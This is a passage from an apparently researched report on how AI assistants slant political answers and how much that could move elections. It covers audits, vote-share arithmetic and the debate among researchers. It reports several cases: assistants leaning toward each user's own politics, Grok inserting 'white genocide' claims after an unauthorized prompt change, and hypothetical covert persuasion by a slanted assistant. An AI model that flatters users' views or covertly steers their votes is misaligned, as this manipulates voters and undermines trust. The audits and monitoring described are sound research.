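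Telling the model about the user had a similar effect. Answers to a self-described liberal and a self-described conservative differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points on a five-point scale, depending on the model. Race, gender, age and education made little difference. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues gave the models this information in a short biography, whereas a real assistant has to infer it from conversation.

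### Scripted users

Timoneda came closer to ordinary conversation by running 7,500 scripted chats. In the abortion chats, the simulated user revealed a political identity over seven messages, asked "So should abortion be legal?" and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Only the user's views differed between these chats. Two AI judges scored each answer from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). They counted an answer as a refusal if it set out both sides without choosing one.

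| System | Refused | When it took a position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | From 8.4 for strongly liberal users to 4.8 for strongly conservative ones |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Mostly with strongly conservative users; moderate on average |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | From about 4 for strongly liberal users to about 0 for strongly conservative ones |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | Never |

Many audits score a refusal as the midpoint of the scale. By that method, every system except GPT would look balanced, although they behaved very differently. Gemma, Google's open-weight model, treated all users alike. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users, some for legal abortion and some against, but in only 3% of its answers to everyone else. Grok refused users of all kinds about equally, and the positions it took were conservative. Grok's averages come from only 122 answers, and Claude's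 from 65.

Two other systems, DeepSeek and Mistral, refused to answer about three-quarters of the direct questions. But they had leaned towards the user's side in earlier replies, while the user was still explaining their views. An audit that scores only the final answer would miss this.

All six systems readily agreed with users about pineapple on pizza, so their restraint on abortion comes from how companies trained or instructed them. On climate change, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave nearly the same answer to everyone. Gemma declined to answer sceptics about half the time. Grok's agreement with the scientific consensus scored 9.6 out of 10 when the user had revealed nothing, but 6.8 with strong sceptics.

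Like Convovo, Timoneda used the API for the closed models. The simulated users also stated their views on a subject just before asking about it, which few people do so thoroughly.

### Users' own accounts

The Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton University avoided both problems by auditing real ChatGPT accounts. Its report, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), covers 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races, in the last four days before the November 2026 midterms. A browser extension sent each question through the user's own account four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and voting advice, such as which Texas Senate candidate to back if the cost of living matters most.

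Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) and were not told whether memory was on. ChatGPT's answers vary even when the setting stays the same, so the researchers first measured how much two answers under the same setting differed. An answer with memory and one without differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than that, or about 0.1 points on the judges' scale.

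Memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party, which is less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. These standard deviations describe the spread of answers, so they can't be compared with the opinion shifts measured in the persuasion experiments. Individual answers sometimes changed much more. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got a balanced answer with memory off, but a recommendation for the Democratic candidate with memory on.

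The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with the assistant's memory turned on. The slant came mainly from what the answers emphasised, since their sources and tone barely changed.

The audit is preliminary and small, and it probably understates personalisation because ChatGPT may have access to a user's name and approximate location even with memory off, so the comparison answers were not fully anonymous. It is still the best evidence on what ordinary users read about the midterms, because it used the actual product and each person's own history. The much larger differences in the scripted chats show how much a model's answers can change when a user states their politics and keeps pressing.

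### Grok

Grok's "white genocide" replies of May 2025 are the documented case of a deployed assistant bringing up a political topic with people who had not asked about it. The replies began on X after someone at xAI changed Grok's instructions. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, the computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got a reply about violence against white farmers. Because the replies made nearly identical points each time, Golbeck inferred that someone had written the response into the system and that it was appearing far more often than intended.

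Grok's replies, which resembled claims Musk had often made about South Africa, had largely stopped by Thursday. xAI said an employee had made an "unauthorized modification" directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in breach of company policy. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to stop staff from changing them without review. It had also blamed an unapproved change that February for Grok's instructions to censor criticism of Musk and Trump.

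Publishing the prompts lets outsiders check one source of slant, but not what a model has learned in training. It also didn't stop xAI from openly changing Grok's politics. In July 2025 xAI gave Grok new instructions to assume that some media information is biased. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok soon told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". According to Brookings, Musk called one of Grok's answers "idiotic" and promised a fix, and a new version gave a different answer the next day. PolitiFact reported that Grok also praised Hitler that month and that xAI took it offline for a time. In tests by the news agency AFP, published by SpaceDaily, the next version sometimes searched Musk's posts before answering a political question.

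The New York Times measured how Grok's politics changed by asking it 41 political questions under the different system prompts xAI had used over time, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion (FlowingData, 2025). Brookings thinks further training most likely caused the changes in Grok's politics. The Times's results from changing the system prompt suggest that a few lines of instructions can also shift many answers, though not always in the intended direction.

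Timoneda ran the abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before testing Grok 4.3, and later compared the two versions. Grok 3 agreed with both sides when it took a position, scoring 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 still moved towards conservative users' views but no longer moved towards those of liberal users, who got answers scoring between 3.9 and 4.7. Averaging almost hides this change, because the two versions averaged 5.1 and 4.7 with refusals counted as neutral. Only one AI judge scored the answers for this comparison, which can't show whether xAI intended the result.

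Not every test finds Grok partisan. Vetto, a company that sells AI evaluations, ranked Grok 4.3 first for neutrality among five models. In conversations of 26 to 30 messages, Grok had a pass rate of 72%, compared with 57% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 34% for GPT-5.5. The test measured whether a model gave way to pressure over a long argument, so a model could score well and still favour one side when it does answer.

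None of these tests measured whether Grok changed its users' opinions. People noticed the May episode within a day because the replies were public and plainly out of place. An instruction that changed only private answers about South Africa would have been much harder to notice.

### What adds up and what cancels

Whether slant can change an election depends on its direction. If an assistant moves every user one point to the right, their average opinion moves by the same amount. If it moves each user one point towards their own side, and the sides are equal in number, the average doesn't change but the gap between the two sides grows by two points.

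An assistant can do both at once. Let *b* be the lean that all users receive, *m* the extra lean towards each user's own side, and *p* the share of users on the left. Counting the left as positive, the average slant is

*b* + *m*(2*p* − 1).

GPT-5.5's abortion answers averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative ones. The midpoint of those two scores is 6.6, which is 1.6 points to the liberal side of the scale's midpoint, so *b* is 1.6. The personal part, *m*, is half the gap between the two scores, or 1.8. With equal numbers of both kinds of user, the personal part cancels and the average slant is 1.6. If 60% were liberal, it would be about 2.0. These figures describe answers to two kinds of scripted user under pressure, and the resulting shift in opinion would be far smaller.

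The slant towards a user's own side that the Princeton group found would cancel out in the same way across ChatGPT's users, apart from any imbalance between the parties. It would not cancel out for an assistant like Grok 4.3, which moved only towards conservatives. Rival assistants with opposite leans partly offset each other, but people tend to choose an assistant whose politics they share, so the combined effect would again be closer to reinforcing existing views than to shifting opinion in one direction.

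The audits did not test whether reinforcing users' views hardens divisions, but there are reasons to expect a small effect. Fisher's team found no measurable effect when a conservative chatbot discussed conservative causes with Republicans. Memory also made only a tiny difference to ChatGPT's answers compared with the slants that researchers have written into chatbots. Agreement could matter more for turnout, since talking with a chatbot that promoted the candidate they already supported made American voters slightly keener to vote.

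A political lean shared across assistants is the greater risk to an election result, and the audits measure it least well. Quizzes detect such a lean in most mainstream models, but they can't show how much of it appears in their ordinary answers.

### What companies mean by neutrality

The companies' stated aims sound similar but differ. OpenAI mainly pursues objectivity, and its Model Spec, the published rules for its models' behaviour, has sections headed "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits". Anthropic measures whether Claude treats opposing requests equally. Meta wants its Llama models to explain both sides of a contentious issue. Metaxa and Engler describe how Google at first restricted what Gemini would say about the 2024 elections in the United States and India, and has since moved towards presenting both sides. Musk has promoted Grok as a "maximally truth-seeking" alternative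 to what he calls woke AI.

Timoneda notes that neither OpenAI's rules nor Anthropic's description of even-handedness covers how a model should treat someone whose politics it has inferred. A company's model could meet the company's stated aim on every test it publishes and still give liberals and conservatives different answers. Refusal, the most cautious policy, has the same weakness if it depends on who asks. A study Timoneda cites found that Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian but only 19% of those asked in English.

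Neutrality can also conflict with accuracy. Metaxa and Engler argue that misinformation is more common on the American right, so a model that treats both sides' claims as equally sound will sometimes mislead people. Brookings argues that true neutrality is unattainable, because training data is biased and even a moderate answer is a political position.

Accuracy and neutrality conflict on factual claims that divide the parties, such as whether people are warming the climate, but mostly not on questions of value. A model can state the evidence on warming and then give the arguments for and against a carbon tax without choosing a side. The answers in Timoneda's audit broadly fit this pattern, with firm statements on climate change and widespread refusals on abortion. Somebody still has to decide which questions are settled, and partisans dispute that too. The Trump administration's 2025 order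 on "woke AI" requires models bought by the federal government to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, but it classes unconscious bias and systemic racism as ideological concepts.

Metaxa and Engler give the example of a model that leaned left after training for truthfulness. This does not prove that accurate answers lean left in general, because a set of true statements could lean one way depending on which facts its makers chose to include. Auditors who define bias as distance from the midpoint between two parties will count some accurate answers as slanted, while those who start from accuracy have to defend their list of facts.

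### Continuous monitoring

Nearly all of these audits cover a few weeks at most, and companies change their models often. Nobody outside xAI can query Grok 3 anymore, so Timoneda could compare two versions of Grok only by using conversations saved in February 2026. If researchers suspect next year that an assistant's answers influenced the 2026 midterms, they will have only the answers that somebody recorded at the time.

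Metaxa and Engler call for systems that put the same questions to many models every day or week and save the answers. Their project, AI Watchman, asks models about hundreds of topics each week. In August 2025, during the fighting in Gaza, it detected a possible rise in GPT-4.1's refusals to answer questions about Israel. The next month, GPT-5 refused more prompts about abortion while the Texas legislature debated a bill on abortion medication. Its refusals returned to normal a week later.

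Metaxa and Engler don't claim to know the cause of either change. With hundreds of topics each week, some jumps will occur by chance, so a single rise that vanishes a week later is weak evidence of a decision by the company. A change that persists, or appears on several related topics at once, would be stronger evidence.

Audits are expensive because an assistant's answers vary, so each prompt has to be repeated. Metaxa and Engler estimate that a reliable result takes 15 to 25 repetitions per prompt. At 20 repetitions, 300 prompts a week would mean 6,000 queries for each model in a single language. Companies could also sue researchers who run these tests, as some social media platforms have done, and Metaxa and Engler want legislators to protect those researchers.

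Repeated queries from a blank account would catch a lean that everyone receives, the kind that matters most for an election result, but would miss slant that depends on the user. Detecting user-dependent slant takes a standing panel of volunteers who let researchers record answers from their own accounts, as the Princeton group did for four days. Surveys of the same volunteers could then show whether their opinions changed when the answers did.

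## How many voters are reached and what that means for a vote count

A slanted answer can change votes only if voters read it. According to the Algorithms+Elections Project, between 8% and 40% of US adults have used AI for election information, depending on how pollsters ask. The lower figure comes from the Pew Research Center and the higher one from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. Any estimate of votes changed is therefore uncertain by at least a factor of five.

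### Why surveys range from 8% to 40%

*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of US adults were using chatbots to find information about that year's elections. Pew surveyed 5,273 people between 12 and 18 October, with a margin of error of 1.5 percentage points (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). The figure leaves out people who used only other AI tools, people who asked only about politics in general, and anyone who first asked about the elections in the last two weeks of the campaign.

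Pollsters get higher figures when they count occasional use. In Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, 2% of adults said they got news from chatbots often, 7% sometimes and 16% rarely. Counting those who said rarely raises the total from 9% to 25%. The 39% of Americans who said in the March 2026 poll that they had used AI to understand politics also include people who did so rarely.

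Other polls cover voters' plans to use chatbots, and similar questions can produce very different answers. Metaxa and Engler cite a February 2026 poll in which 39% of US voters said they were very or somewhat likely to use chatbots to learn about candidates or elections. The newsletter caucusai, in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, reports a May survey by the polling firm Change Research in which 15% of registered voters planned to get political information this way.

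Differences between surveys can also create false trends. Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups* cites a finding that about one in seven US voters used AI for election information in 2024. Compared with Pew's 8%, use would appear to have almost halved in two years. Pew Research Center (2026) also found that 44% of adults used ChatGPT in February 2026, whereas only 23% had ever used it by early 2024. Use for election information probably didn't fall while overall use nearly doubled, so the surveys must have counted different things.

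The 8% is a reasonable low estimate of how many people deliberately used a chatbot during the campaign, and 40% is a generous high estimate. Usage among voters may differ from usage among all adults. In Pew's October survey, 11% of adults under 50 used chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of older adults, who vote at higher rates. But people who follow politics closely are more likely both to vote and to ask a chatbot about politics.

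Most people who use chatbots for election information want facts. Among those in Pew's October survey, 76% had looked for candidates' positions and 71% had checked something they had heard or read. Fewer, 40%, had sought suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for, and they make up about 3% of all adults.

### British voters and search summaries

In the United Kingdom, 13% of eligible voters used chatbots for election information in the week before the 2024 election, according to Metaxa and Engler. They also describe an experiment in which participants researched climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Those who used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model gained as much political knowledge as those who used Google Search.

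Most British voters who asked a chatbot therefore probably lost little by not searching the web, though Metaxa and Engler also cite research suggesting that people learn less deeply from AI summaries. A chatbot's answers could still be slanted even if its users learned as much as people who searched the web.

Surveys about chatbots may miss the most common form of exposure, AI summaries in search results. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, reports that 77% of US adults see these summaries at least sometimes, up from 65% in Pew's survey the year before. Fewer people may read them, since only 60% told Pew in February 2026 that they ever did. None of these surveys measured how many summaries were about an election. If Google slanted its summaries, it could reach far more voters than most chatbot companies could, but each voter would read a few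 sentences instead of having a conversation.

### Few conversations, but more people

Company data seem to show much less political use than the surveys do. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 US conversations with Claude from one week in late September. About 5.75% (about 14,400 conversations) touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% (about 1,275) were about elections or voting, and 0.01% (about 25) asked whom or what to vote for.

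The figures are compatible because Anthropic counted conversations and Pew counted people. Someone who asks for recipes 60 times and about a Senate race once still counts as a person who has used a chatbot for the election. If *n* is the average number of conversations per user, *q* is the share of conversations about elections, and *k* is the average number of election conversations among people who have any, then the share of users who have asked about elections is

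*nq* / *k*.

In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, participants in the covert group had about 65 conversations each. With *n* at 65 and *q* at 0.0051, the average user has 0.33 election conversations. If each person who asks about elections does so twice, about 17% of users have asked, and if each does so three times, 11% have. Pew's October survey found that 15% of chatbot users were looking for election information, which falls between these two estimates. The comparison is rough because Velez and colleagues paid people to use their assistant, and Claude's users may differ from other chatbot users.

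The figures for voting advice match less closely. At a rate of 0.01%, at most about one user in 150 would ask for a voting recommendation over 65 conversations. In Pew's survey, roughly 6% of chatbot users had sought suggestions on how to choose. Some of them may have asked for a comparison of candidates on an issue, which Anthropic wouldn't count as asking whom to vote for. Claude is also a poor guide to the whole market, since only 6% of adults said they used it in February.

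People use AI assistants for politics much more as voting approaches. On Election Day, about 10% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). That is about ten times the share in September. Any effect of these late conversations has little time to fade before people vote, but contact late in a general election has changed very few votes.

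Anthropic also found that people were much more likely to want help weighing their options or deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures than in better-known contests. Campaign messages have had larger effects on ballot measures, so people may be most exposed to AI advice in the same contests where they are easiest to persuade.

### Exposure, acceptance and cost

Chen and colleagues' framework can be written as a product of exposure and acceptance:

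share persuaded = share exposed × share of those exposed who change their minds.

A chatbot that is persuasive in an experiment can still have little effect if few people talk with it. Fewer than 1% of the people who saw Chen and colleagues' adverts talked with the chatbot. If it changed the minds of 13% of those who talked with it, as it did on college tuition in a survey, it would have persuaded about one in 870 of the people who saw the adverts.

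This makes exposure a large part of a campaign's costs. If each conversation costs $5 to arrange and one in 20 permanently changes a voter's mind, each persuaded voter costs $100. In the 2025 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues simulated these costs and estimated $48 to $74 per voter persuaded by a chatbot, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaigning. They also judged ordinary campaigning much easier to expand, because a campaign can buy more airtime but can't easily get millions of people to talk with its chatbot.

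A company whose assistant people already use avoids the cost of recruiting them.

### From users to votes

The effect of overt persuasion on a two-candidate race can be estimated by multiplying five numbers:

shift in vote share = *a* × *s* × *o* × *c* × *d*.

Here *a* is the share of voters who use AI for the election, *s* is the share of those voters who use the slanted assistant, and *o* is the share of its users who oppose the favoured side. *c* is the share of those opponents who switch, and *d*, the persistence, is the share of those switches that last until polling day.

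The table applies this to an imaginary electorate of one million voters. All three cases assume that half of the people who use AI for the election use the slanted assistant, and that half of those users oppose the side it favours.

| Step | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI for the election | 80,000 (8%) | 150,000 (15%) | 400,000 (40%) |
| Use the slanted assistant | 40,000 | 75,000 | 200,000 |
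| Oppose the favoured side | 20,000 | 37,500 | 100,000 |
| Switch after using it | 600 (3%) | 1,875 (5%) | 10,000 (10%) |
| Still switched on polling day | 198 (33%) | 938 (50%) | 10,000 (100%) |
| Shift in vote share | 0.02 points | 0.09 points | 1 point |
| Change in margin | 0.04 points | 0.19 points | 2 points |

The margin changes by twice the shift in vote share. The switching rates of 3% and 5% are close to those Lin and colleagues found for Trump and Harris. The high case doubles the larger rate to allow for less familiar candidates. The low case counts only the third of the effect that remained after a month, and the high case assumes that everyone votes before any of the effect fades. The middle case assumes that 50% remains, which is between the two and isn't based on any study.

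### What drives the fiftyfold range

The high estimate is about 50 times the low one. Use of AI for the election accounts for a factor of five, and the switching rate and persistence each account for a factor of a little over three. Better surveys of AI use would therefore narrow the range more than better measurement of either of the other two.

The high case also combines two assumptions that are unlikely to hold together. Its 40% figure comes from a broad measure of AI use, which probably includes many people who asked only one question. It then assumes an effect on all of them twice as large as the strongest one from a whole persuasive conversation about the US presidential race. If a measure counts more people as AI users because it includes brief use, the average effect per person should be smaller.

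All three cases assume that everyone who uses the slanted assistant for the election has a persuasive conversation. If only the 40% who seek suggestions on how to choose have one, the shifts in vote share fall to 0.008, 0.04 and 0.4 points. The actual reduction could be smaller, because a slanted summary of candidates' positions may also sway people who never ask for advice.

All three cases assume that the slanted assistant has a share of one half, but the actual share depends heavily on the company. Pew Research Center found that in February 2026, 49% of US adults used any chatbot, 44% used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok and 6% Claude. Many people used more than one. About nine in ten chatbot users had used ChatGPT, compared with about one in six for Grok. A share of half is therefore plausible for ChatGPT but far too high for Grok or Claude. With a share of 10%,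 the high case falls from 1 point to 0.2 points.

A partisan assistant may also have fewer users to persuade, because people tend to choose an assistant that matches their politics. If only a quarter of its users oppose the side it favours, every result in the table falls by half.

The switching rate could be higher for a ballot measure. In Chen and colleagues' 2026 experiment, the four leading models changed the minds of about 15% of people who disagreed with them on a policy. If 8% of voters use AI and the effect doesn't fade, that rate would shift the vote by 0.3 points. If two-thirds of the effect fades, the shift would be 0.1 points.

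### The covert case

Covert persuasion needs a different calculation, because it can reach people who never ask about the election. Suppose 30% of voters use the slanted assistant for any purpose, and half of them oppose the policy it favours. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted a mock vote on basic income by 1 percentage point among people whose views the assistant argued against. This gives

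0.30 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0015,

or 0.15 points of vote share and 0.3 points of margin. The calculation has no separate step for exposure, because the 1-point average already includes participants who never saw the argument. It also assumes that people vote right after the eight weeks.

The 1-point estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the shift in vote share could be anywhere from 0.24 points against the favoured side to 0.56 points towards it. Combining the experiment's three questions gives a more precise estimate. Their average effect is 0.034 SD, or about 1.7 points in an evenly split vote, which would shift the vote share by 0.26 points, with a range from zero to about 0.5.

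The covert result is larger than the low and middle cases, although the effect on each opponent is smaller, because the slant reaches many more people and the calculation leaves out fading. If only a third of the effect remained on polling day, the shift would fall from 0.15 to 0.05 points. Opinions on basic income also move more easily than votes for president, so 0.15 points is probably too high for a presidential race.

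### Compared with recent close elections

A company could change the winner only if its assistant's slant favoured the side that would otherwise narrowly lose. The table compares the calculated changes in margin with the winner's lead in five close votes.

| Vote | Winner's lead | Smallest case that exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| California's 13th congressional district, 2024 | 0.09 points (187 votes) | Middle (0.19) |
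| US presidential election in Georgia, 2020 | 0.24 points | Covert (0.30) |
| US presidential election in Wisconsin, 2024 | 0.9 points | High (2.0) |
| Polish presidential election, 2025 | 1.8 points | High (2.0) |
| British referendum on EU membership, 2016 | 3.8 points | None |

The low case would have changed the result of very few elections. It shifts the margin by 0.04 points, which is less than half the lead in the California race but more than the 537-vote lead that decided Florida and the presidency in 2000. In the high case, a company could have changed several national results by shifting the margin 2 points, but that case depends on an unlikely combination of inputs.

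Nobody knows in advance which race will be close enough for a tenth of a point to matter, but a company that slanted a national assistant wouldn't need to, because the slant would reach voters in every race at once. It wouldn't change the winner where the favoured side was already winning or far behind. A presidential candidate who is behind in several decisive states would need a shift large enough to overcome the deficit in all of them.

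Neither ordinary polls nor the election result could show whether a slanted assistant had moved one voter in a thousand. Pew's October survey of more than 5,000 people, for example, had a margin of error of 1.5 points, about 16 times the shift in the middle case.

### What the formula leaves out

The calculation for overt persuasion counts only people who change sides, but an assistant could also get more of the favoured side's supporters to vote. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, Trump supporters who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot rated their chance of voting 2.6 points higher. If that translated fully into turnout, 100 supporters would add 2.6 votes to their candidate's margin. In the low case, 3 of 100 opponents switch, which adds 6 votes to the margin before any fading. Turnout could therefore add up to about two-fifths as much as switching, though people often say they will vote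 and then don't.

An assistant could also affect turnout without persuading anyone. Among people who used chatbots for election information in October 2026, 40% had asked about registration, polling places or voting by mail. If an assistant gave less helpful answers to one side's supporters, some of those supporters might not vote.

Assistants with opposite biases can offset each other, but only in proportion to their reach. If ChatGPT and Grok leaned equally far in opposite directions, and their users were equally persuadable, Grok, used by 8% of adults, would cancel less than a fifth of the effect of ChatGPT, used by 44%. People who use both would hear both sides. The offset would be smaller still if most Grok users already supported the side it favoured.

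The switching rates come from experiments in which nobody else countered what the chatbot said, whereas in a real campaign, rival campaigns, news outlets and friends also respond to what voters have heard. The median estimate from Chen and colleagues' experts was that online adverts keep 14% of the effect measured in a survey. If the same were true of assistants, the high case would fall from 1 point to 0.14 points, though that discount may be too severe for assistants.

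The formula counts each voter once, however often they ask a chatbot about an election. A third of chatbot users told Pew in February that they used one several times a day or more, and some of them may ask about an election many times. Repeated exposure could increase the effect, but more exposure did not measurably do so in the basic income experiment, so there is little reason to multiply the effect by the number of conversations.

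People who change their minds may also persuade others. If each person who switches persuades an average of *r* others, and they do the same in turn, the total grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − *r*).

If one in ten persuaded people persuades somebody else, *r* is 0.1 and the total grows by about 11%. It would double only if *r* were 0.5. But friends and relatives can also talk someone out of a new opinion, and the follow-up surveys already reflect some of that influence. The experiments recorded only the participants' own opinions, so they provide no estimate of *r*.

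## Which risks to elections and democracy are plausible and which are overstated

Most researchers in this field accept that chatbots can change minds in experiments and that few voters hold long political conversations with them. They still disagree about how much danger this poses, partly because "AI could swing an election" can mean anything from a company secretly favouring a candidate to a chatbot giving a voter the wrong registration deadline. Assessing these risks requires different evidence, and some could damage a democracy without changing who wins.

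### The sceptics' case

Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that generative AI had little influence on the results of the 2023 and 2024 elections, in which nearly half the world's population could vote. They argue that politicians' willingness to lie and break norms mattered far more than AI, which commentators had predicted would wreck the elections.

Their main explanation is that mass persuasion is hard with any tool. Most voters have long-standing party loyalties, and new information moves them only slightly. In one large experiment, an eight-month advertising campaign aimed at 2 million persuadable voters had only small effects on turnout. Another experiment removed political adverts from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. It found no effect on political knowledge, polarisation, opinions of the candidates or turnout.

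The 2024 elections are weak evidence about AI assistants, though, because the predictions were mostly about deepfakes, misinformation and targeted adverts, and far fewer people used assistants then.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts that the newest models are very persuasive once a conversation is under way. He argues that getting someone's attention is harder, and that shifting a view they already hold is harder still.

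Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that every campaign and intelligence agency can use these models, so if they persuaded people as well in the world as in experiments, somebody should have noticed by now. This is a good argument against large effects, but small ones could go unnoticed, because neither polls nor election results would reveal a shift of a tenth of a percentage point. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also doubts that the experimental results carry over, but warns that researchers understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity.

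Tappin, who also worked on the 2025 *Science* study of 19 models, raises a different objection in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, arguing that the effect of using a chatbot depends on what people would have done otherwise. A mildly slanted answer may leave a voter worse informed if it replaces an official voter guide, but better informed if it replaces a partisan website.

### The worried case

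Epstein claims that companies secretly influence undecided voters with "ephemeral experiences", such as search suggestions, that disappear after use and leave no record. He told senators that a "technological elite" already controls American democracy.

Metaxa and Engler do not make this claim. They compare the present to the start of widespread social media use two decades ago, when researchers also lacked the records they would later need. They add that persuasive AI is not inherently good or bad, and that its net effect depends on how its information compares with that from other sources. Tappin takes a similar position.

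According to Scaling Laws' *The Persuasion Machine* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview, David Rand, who worked on several of the persuasion experiments, discussed how training models to be more persuasive also makes them less accurate. A voter could therefore change sides because of false claims that sound like evidence. Rand also discussed what this loss of accuracy implies for openness about training data and system prompts.

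### Where they part

Much of the dispute is about how many people are exposed to political content from AI. Sceptics mostly count people who choose to discuss politics with a chatbot, and few people do. Metaxa and Engler also count AI text in search results, which many more people see but read only briefly. The sceptics' case is stronger for conversations than for search summaries, because nobody has measured how often those summaries concern an election.

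Sceptics point out that the effects of a single message fade, while those who are more worried expect the effects of daily use to build up over years. No experiment has lasted long enough to settle whether they do.

Velez and colleagues argue that covert persuasion by an AI assistant must appear in its answers, where outside testers can find it. Epstein, Metaxa and Engler in effect reply that testers can find it only if they are recording answers at the time. These positions are compatible, and all of these researchers call for or run some form of monitoring.

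The risk also depends on which source of information the assistant replaces, and that varies by country and by election. Voters have many other sources on presidential candidates but may have almost none on candidates for county judge.

### A company secretly swings a national election

Epstein told the Senate that Google could shift between 6.4 and 25.5 million votes in 2024. Roughly 155 million people voted for president that year, so this would be 4 to 16 points of vote share. The high estimate given earlier for a slanted assistant was 1 point, and even that combined several unlikely assumptions. Search engines reach more people than assistants do, but Epstein found his larger effects among voters choosing between politicians they barely knew.

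Persuasion is also harder to keep secret at a larger scale. Velez and colleagues conclude that it would be hard to persuade people both effectively and undetected through a chatbot's instructions alone. A company could try to avoid notice by slanting answers only for undecided users in a few states during the last two weeks of a campaign. Testers with blank accounts would probably miss this, but the slant would reach far fewer voters, and the employees who set it up could still reveal it.

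Epstein's example shows that monitoring might work. He says Google stopped manipulating an election on the day three senators sent its chief executive a letter based on his data. A change in what his volunteers saw doesn't prove that Google had been manipulating the election, or that the letter caused the change. But if Epstein is right, outsiders detected the influence while it was happening and stopped it.

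A secret shift of several points in a national election is very unlikely, and the evidence for this is fairly strong. A shift of a tenth of a point is feasible and could decide an extremely close race. None of the evidence shows that an AI company has tried to cause such a shift.

### An owner openly slants a popular assistant

The fear is that a rich owner with strong views could address millions of people through an AI assistant they use for everyday tasks. xAI already did this in 2025, when it openly changed Grok's politics.

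An assistant's political bias has less effect when users know about it. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, expects people to discount a chatbot they distrust, as they already do with politicians and news outlets. In the experiment that warned people about ChatGPT's partisan lean, the warning cut its persuasive effect by up to 28%. This supports Simon's view, although most of the effect remained even with the strongest warning. People also tend to choose an assistant whose politics they share, so its owner has fewer opponents to persuade.

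A slanted AI assistant gives its owner an advantage over the owner of a partisan newspaper, because many users may not know about the slant even when it is public knowledge. People usually buy a newspaper for its coverage of public affairs and know roughly where it stands, but someone who uses an assistant for spreadsheets may never have heard about a dispute over its politics.

More owners of AI assistants will probably give them a political bias. If a biased assistant has as many users as Grok, which 8% of US adults used in February 2026, the effect on a national vote is likely to be small. This judgement deserves moderate confidence, but it would not apply to an assistant with ChatGPT's reach, especially one that employers or phone makers had chosen for their users.

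### A small shared slant over many years

Most mainstream assistants lean left on political quizzes, and one conversation with an ordinary model shifts political opinions by between zero and about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Whether these shifts add up over years depends on how quickly they fade.

Suppose ordinary use pushes a person's opinion by *e* points every month, and a share *k* of what has accumulated survives each further month. The total then approaches

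*e* / (1 − *k*).

If *e* is 0.1 points and *k* is 0.4, the total levels off at about 0.17 points, however long the person uses the assistant. That value of *k* is close to the survival rate Hackenburg and colleagues found one month after a persuasive conversation.

But opinions in the longest follow-up did not fade at that steady rate. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after about ten months. If only 40% had survived each month, about a thousandth of a point would have remained. Some of the effect evidently fades much more slowly than the rest. If 15% of each monthly push of 0.1 points never faded, ten years of use would add

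120 × 0.1 × 0.15 = 1.8 points,

more than ten times the first estimate.

The second calculation assumes that each push has the same effect as the last, and there is little evidence for that. More frequent exposure to the basic income argument did not measurably increase its effect, and six months of altered social media feeds had no more effect than one week had in another experiment. People may also stop reacting to a slant they have seen many times. But eight weeks and six months are short compared with ten years.

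A slow shift in opinion might not show in election results. If the whole electorate gradually moved left, right-wing parties could adopt more left-wing policies and keep winning about half the time. Comparing vote shares before and after would then not reveal the change.

Years of shared slant could plausibly move opinion by a point or two, but no experiment has shown it. This effect is harder to judge than any other way a slant could work, and confidence in any estimate should be low.

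### Assistants that reinforce each side

Many people worry that assistants will tell liberals and conservatives what they want to hear and drive them apart. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) offers a milder version of this view, predicting that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits, that most people will keep consuming little political news, and that lasting changes in public opinion will be rare.

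Metaxa and Engler cite one piece of evidence from outside experiments, an analysis of the largest political forum on Reddit. It found that ideological divisions grew after ChatGPT's release, while toxicity and hostility between the parties fell. Reddit's users may have changed for other reasons at the same time, and posts written with AI may simply be more polite. Still, the finding suggests that people can move apart on the issues without disliking each other more.

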